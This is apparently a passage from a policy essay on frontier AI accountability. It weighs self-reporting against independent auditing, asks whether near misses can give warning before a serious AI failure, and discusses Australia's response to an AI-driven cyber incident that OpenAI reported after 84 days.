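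A company's statements carry little weight unless an outsider checks them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) rates frontier companies' voluntary commitments as failing on accountability because self-reporting was the only check. It appeared before six companies promised to hire auditors. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that, for companies that provide access to AI models, some kinds of attestation mean little without a trusted verifier, which pure self-regulation does not supply. It accepts, though, that an industry could set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors.

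The most worrying difference is that the first serious failure of frontier AI may be too large to learn from. When hospitals, laboratories and aircraft makers made terrible mistakes, there was still time to change the rules. The usual reply is that warning signs come before disasters. Safety engineers treat near misses as early signs of trouble, and aviation requires companies to report serious incidents as well as crashes.

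Australia's experience gives this reply some support. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. The government adopted independent assessment of models as policy within two months of OpenAI's email. But it had abandoned the 2024 proposal, which aimed "to avoid catastrophic harm before it occurs", while the harm was still hypothetical.

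Learning from near misses also depends on hearing about them. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government, and did so through a general inbox that staff checked once a day.
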